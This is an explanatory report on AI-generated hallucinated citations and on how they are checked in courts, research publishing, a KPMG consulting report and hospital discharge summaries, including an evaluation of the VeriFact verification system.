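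The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by 1,644 between mid-December and late November, so he must have found at least 250 decisions from before 2026 late. He has had the least time to find decisions from the most recent quarters.

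Models did not improve steadily in a test by Liu and colleagues, who gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to look up. The test did not include models from 2026, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation.

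### What courts require

Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations, whatever tool produced them. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a criminal appeal brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them and said she had not used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the citations came from, but it repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. An online tracker of AI failures still listed the case as involving generative AI.

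Some courts' rules require filers to verify their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes one rule that requires them to check that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Using a specialist product does not meet this requirement. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that search real databases still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

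Penalties vary. In Mata v. Avianca, the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a filing with at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written, in effect using it to verify its own output. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that, more recently, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

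If the filer does not check, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. People without a lawyer are in the hardest position, since they are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to subscribe to a commercial database. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free public database covers nearly all decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect people to check a case with "a simple search".

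### Invented references in research papers

Reference checking in publishing resembles the first step of legal checking. Software compares each entry's title, authors, journal and identifier with catalogues and the web. An editor or conference organiser then has to decide whether a mismatch comes from an invented reference, an author's mistake or a gap in the catalogue.

GPTZero, an American company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 confirmed hallucinations in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The company had earlier found 50 hallucinations in papers under review for another conference, ICLR.

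Each entry in the list has a comment on what failed to match, so readers can repeat the check. Some of the invented references are obvious. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another lists "John Smith and Jane Doe" as the authors for a journal article whose identifier does not exist. Others look plausible until someone checks them. One combines the title of a real paper on predicting clicks with the authors, year and conference from another real paper.

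Other entries are harder to classify. One cites a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds a person who did not write it, and names the wrong conference. Another lists the right authors for a real paper but gives the wrong title. A careless person could make either mistake without AI. The checker's classification matters because, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, both conferences treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction.

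GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the findings, which it used to promote its citation checker. Lichtenberg reports in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (2026) that by October 2026 GPTZero had $30 million in annual recurring revenue and the writing-software company Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, had agreed to buy it. This commercial interest is a reason to check the entries, but not to dismiss them. A list of confirmed cases also cannot show how often the software is wrong, because it leaves out the flags that people rejected and the invented references that the software missed.

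*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) suggests that non-existent references are a problem well beyond AI conferences. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a medical archive. It estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 alone did not exist, a figure it calls conservative. These references were spread thinly over many papers and were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

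### Contesting a flag

A reference checker will flag some genuine works, for the same reason that Gemini flagged genuine court cases. A catalogue may lack a book chapter or a workshop paper, or list a preprint under a title that its authors later changed. The software should therefore label a flagged work "not found", and only a person who has investigated should call it invented.

Authors can usually resolve a flagged reference by sending a working link, a library record or a copy of the work. They need to know which reference the software flagged, where it searched and what failed to match, and they need time to reply before an editor rejects the paper. The editor can then let them correct a wrong year or a missing name, and reserve penalties for cited works that nobody can produce.

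Flags for AI-written text are much harder to contest, because no document proves who wrote a paragraph. In 2026, NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on 969 submissions to its position paper track, and 273 received the maximum score. Audits had put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so chance errors would explain only about one of these. But the maximum score means that the detector attributes some text in every part of a paper to AI, not that AI wrote the whole paper. The score also doesn't show whether the references are real.

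### The KPMG report

Consulting firms publish research without the outside reviewers that journals use. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, examined the report. Of its 45 citations, only five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 pointed to real sources but gave reworded titles or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*.

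City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports 40 fake titles out of 45. This is consistent with the breakdown, but readers could conclude that 40 sources did not exist, when most of them did.

The worse errors in KPMG's report were in the text, which made false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that all four disputed the claims and that the Financial Times verified the errors. A reference checker could have warned KPMG that its citations were unreliable, but someone had to read the sources or ask the organisations to discover that the examples were wrong. KPMG could have done this before publication.

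The pattern of errors suggests that someone used an AI research tool without checking its output, but *Incident 1563* (AI Incident Database, 2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

### Checking hospital summaries with VeriFact

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. A language model can draft it from the notes, but checking the draft means searching those notes for each statement. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford that automates this checking.

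VeriFact splits the summary into statements and the patient's notes into facts. For each statement it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, along with the date and type of the note each came from. A language model then labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason. "Not supported" covers statements that the notes contradict or only partly support. "Not addressed" means the notes do not mention it.

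In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 statements. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for the man's breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, it was for a procedure. VeriFact also found no mention, in the notes it retrieved, of a history of heart-muscle disease or of vomiting on arrival.

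The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from a public collection of intensive-care records. Half of the summaries were the doctors' originals, and a language model wrote the rest. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct. When all three disagreed, other doctors decided the label.

This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, a doctor would need 73 minutes to check the 30 statements in the example, so few doctors could check every generated summary this way.

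### Is it better than a doctor?

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. On the model-written summaries, these are the figures behind that comparison:

| Unit checked | Agreement among clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The two columns measure different things, because two clinicians can disagree because of either one's mistake, while VeriFact loses credit only for its own. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time, choose between only two labels and make mistakes independently, they will agree on 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89% of statements. By the same reasoning, agreement of 84.7% corresponds to about 92% accuracy. On this rough estimate, VeriFact does about as well as a clinician on whole sentences and worse on single claims.

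High agreement is also weak evidence of how many errors VeriFact catches, because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported. The three clinicians often disagreed about which statements were wrong, so no verifier could match them reliably on errors. Among statements that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement, so all three rarely gave that label to the same statement.

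### Where VeriFact is weak

VeriFact did worse on summaries that doctors had written. Even with the two negative labels merged, it matched the final labels on only about 79% of statements. The doctors had spoken to the patients and read notes from other parts of the hospital that were not in the collection VeriFact searched, so it could find no support for many of their statements. Chung and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen when a doctor edits a model's draft. If the doctor adds something the patient said that morning, VeriFact may flag it.

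VeriFact also treats the medical record as true. Records contain wrong diagnoses and old information that staff have copied from note to note, and the older notes remain after someone corrects the error in a new one. A generated summary that repeats the error can therefore pass the check. For a patient who is new to the hospital, the record may contain almost nothing to check a summary against.

VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and an allergy left out of a summary could be more dangerous than a wrong detail. It can also produce faulty claims when it splits up a sentence. One summary listed several tests and the conditions they had ruled out. VeriFact extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which that scan cannot show.

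The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them and judged them. It is now old, and models tend to accept their own mistakes, so a newer and different model might do better. A longer list of facts might also help, because agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers used.

### How the fields differ

| | Courts | Publishing | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the source | Authoritative, but free databases have gaps | Good for journal articles, weaker for other works | Specific to the patient, but incomplete and sometimes wrong |
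| Cost of a missed error | A penalty for the filer, wasted court time or a wrong ruling | Misled readers and errors that later papers repeat | Possible harm to the patient |
| Time for review | Often days before filing, less for the court | Weeks, but for thousands of papers at once | Often minutes |

A missed error can do the most harm in medicine, where the source is also the least reliable and doctors have the least time. A hospital therefore has good reason to send doctors only the most serious flags, such as those about medicines, allergies and diagnoses, with the relevant note beside each one. Courts and publishers can look up every citation, because a look-up takes little effort and a missing work is easy to investigate. Their reviewers can then focus on whether the sources support the text.

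Most of the evidence in these fields is about detection. Liu and colleagues counted planted errors that software found in legal briefs, and Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact's labels with doctors' labels. Neither study gave the software to lawyers or doctors and counted the errors left in their finished documents. Yin counted errors in finished papers, which shows how many get past existing safeguards but not how many a reference checker would have prevented. The fall in court cases could be due to better models, more careful lawyers or decisions that Charlotin has yet to find.

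The heart-guideline study by Masimov and colleagues measured errors before and after correction, but the system corrected its answers without a doctor's help. It also answered general medical questions instead of summarising a patient's record.
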